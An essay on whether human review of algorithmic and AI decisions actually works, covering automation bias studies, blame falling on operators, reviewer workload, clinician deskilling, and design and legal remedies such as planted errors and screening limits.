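A caseworker could have stopped Robodebt's false bills only if she had the payslips and the authority to cancel a debt. Rules that require human oversight are often written as if reviewers will have both the information and the authority they need, and as if those who do will notice when the software is wrong.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

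*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they describe a reviewer who can overrule the algorithm, understands how it works and weighs all the other evidence.

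Green argues that people can't reliably correct an algorithm's decisions. Police officers in London who checked matches from live facial recognition judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges do overrule risk scores, but often to detain defendants whom the algorithm would have released, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white ones with the same score. Explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. Crootof and colleagues describe a similar problem as the MABA-MABA trap, the false hope of combining the strengths of people and machines.

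Green also objects that a promise of oversight makes a bad algorithm look acceptable. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if a score can't change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can, the court's worries about its accuracy still apply.

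He would make a government agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The agency could go ahead only after public review and approval. If officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections, he thinks they should improve it or stop using it.

His criticism applies only to human oversight as he defines it, which is a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular prediction or decision. It doesn't cover audits, for example. He also mentions an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff who screen reports of child neglect overrode many of an algorithm's errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied a period when a technical fault had made some scores wrong, and found that the staff were less likely to follow wrong scores than correct ones. The screeners also had the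 caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit.

### Who takes the blame

An overseer who can't prevent an accident may still protect the company that built the system from blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, except that they protect the technology instead of the driver.

Her examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. When a pilot did lower the nose, the warning came back, so the correct action set off an alarm. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew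 about the sensor problem and had begun replacing the parts on that model.

Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. So when the handover goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

She also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The software misclassified her, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers. The company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one a few months before the crash.

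Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave at least six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians had no way of knowing about the fault, and investigators had traced it to the manufacturer before the story became public. Elish expects operators to take the blame mainly when an accident makes news at once. She relies on a few well-known cases, which don't show how often operators are blamed. When they are, the firm bears less of the harm from its errors and has less reason to make the overseer effective.

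### When the software is wrong

Researchers can measure automation bias by giving professionals advice that is sometimes deliberately wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms on a standard scale and showed them grades that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main part of the experiment, 12 of the 40 suggested grades were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
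|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 71% |

The last column is calculated from the other two for an error rate of 12 in 40. The software's suggestions were right 70% of the time, so only the very experienced radiologists did as well as the software. All three groups rejected about one in five correct suggestions. If they rejected correct suggestions at the same rate with software that was wrong only 5% of the time, even the very experienced group would be right in about 80% of cases, compared with 95% for the software alone. However, radiologists often disagree about neighbouring grades, so some of these "errors" may matter little to the patient.

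Training doesn't seem to solve the problem. Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three cases. This group scored 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who received sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the bad advice lowered scores by about 23 percentage points on the cases where it appeared. However, the cases were only written, and a real patient might have said something that contradicted ChatGPT.

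Automation bias is much older than chatbots. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites simulator studies in which professional pilots made errors around 55% of the time, even though they had the information they needed to catch the problem. The figure matches the result of a small experiment that Mosier and colleagues published in 1998.

### More cases for the same reviewer

These experiments contained far more errors than a reviewer of good software would see, and people find rare things harder to spot. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's regular screening work over nine months, so that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. The study didn't involve AI, but a reviewer whose software is nearly always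 right faces a similar task.

Reading faster also increases mistakes. In a pilot study by Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015), five radiologists read some abdominal scans at their normal speed and others twice as fast. They missed something important on 10% of the scans at normal speed and 27% at the faster speed.

A firm that must keep its reviewers can therefore still save money by giving each of them more cases. Suppose ten reviewers each spend six hours a day checking decisions and cost $30 an hour, and the software gets 1% of decisions wrong. The catch rates below are invented, and assume that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as they speed up.

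| Decisions per day | Seconds per case | Cost per case | Errors | Share caught | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 216 | $1.80 | 10 | 60% | 6 | 4 |
| 5,000 | 43 | $0.36 | 50 | 30% | 15 | 35 |
| 20,000 | 11 | $0.09 | 200 | 5% | 10 | 190 |

The firm still employs ten people and can truthfully say that a person reviews every decision. It would need 200 reviewers to give each of the 20,000 cases the original 216 seconds. Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds per claim, even less than the reviewers in the last row.

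The ten reviewers could catch more errors by checking fewer cases. If the software could identify the riskiest 1,000 of the 20,000 decisions, and those contained half the errors, the reviewers could spend 216 seconds on each and catch 60 errors instead of ten. But a law that required a person to review every decision would forbid this. A strict oversight rule can therefore leave more errors uncorrected than a looser one, unless it also makes the firm hire more people.

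### Colonoscopy without the AI

A reviewer may also lose the skill needed to catch errors. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025), a study of four clinics in Poland. In late 2021 the clinics introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. They used it on some days and not on others.

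Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI software arrived with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the software arrived and 22.4% afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

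The doctors may have come to rely on the software and looked less carefully without it. But nobody randomly assigned them to work with or without AI over the whole period, so something else may have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that colonoscopies had nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and that the extra work might explain the result. That is possible, but these figures cover only diagnostic colonoscopies. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, freeing the clinics to take more diagnostic patients, so the doctors' total workload may have risen much less.

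The fall is harder to interpret because, even with the software on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients. That was slightly below the rate before the software arrived, although the difference could be due to chance. If the doctors had only lost skill, we might expect the software to have made up for it. A change in the patients could have lowered both rates. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

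*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but three of the doctors with lower rates did few examinations after AI. Once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, the less experienced group's final rate was about the same as at the start.

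The two studies may both be right. Pedersen and colleagues measured performance after the doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. A person who reviews AI output every day is more like the Polish doctors. The Norwegian trial also can't rule out a modest effect, since its confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall of about five percentage points. Both studies tested how well doctors worked without the software, not whether they could catch its mistakes.

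### What makes review work

Green accepts that better design could improve human oversight but doubts it could fix all the flaws. One promising method is to make reviewers record their own judgment before they see the software's. In a study of 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that people relied less on wrong advice under this and similar techniques than when they got the advice with an explanation. Participants also liked these techniques least. Forming a judgment first takes almost as long as doing the task without software, so a firm that adopted AI to save time has little reason to require it for every case.

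Organisations can also plant errors to see whether reviewers catch them. Airport security agencies insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tell the screener it was a test. This measures how many threats screeners notice and also means they see threats more often. If 1% of 1,000 decisions are wrong and a firm adds 100 planted errors, 10% of the decisions the reviewer sees are wrong instead of 1%. If she catches 60 of the 100, her true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones, because a lawyer who spots every invented citation may still miss a real case cited for a claim it doesn't support.

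The share of decisions that a reviewer overturns is easier to measure but much less informative. Green found official guidance that treats a decision as automated if people agree with the software too often. Suppose two reviewers each check 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and each overturns 50. One corrects 40 errors and overturns ten correct decisions. The other chooses at random, correcting two or three errors and overturning correct decisions the rest of the time. Both have an override rate of 5%. A rate close to zero is a reason to investigate, but a target for overrides would reward the random reviewer as much as the careful one.

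The World Economic Forum article recommends that reviewers regularly practise without AI to maintain their skills, as pilots practise flying by hand, and that they demonstrate they can override the system. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the EU's AI Act refer to the latest research on automation bias, and hold both developers and the organisations that use their systems accountable. That could turn the Act's vague duty to make overseers aware of the bias into specific tests and working conditions.

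American law already sets such conditions for people who screen cervical smears for cancer. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some laboratories paid screeners by the slide, and that overworked screeners were missing cancers. Congress passed a law the next year. The resulting rules limit each screener to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which allows nearly five minutes per slide. Laboratories must recheck at least 10% of the cases that screeners call normal, and screeners must regularly pass a test on slides with known answers.

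Software now picks out the parts of a slide that a screener should look at. If she examines only those parts, the slide counts as half a slide towards the daily limit, so she can check up to 200 a day, with about two and a half minutes for each. The rule lets the laboratory benefit from the software but limits how much the laboratory can speed up the screener.
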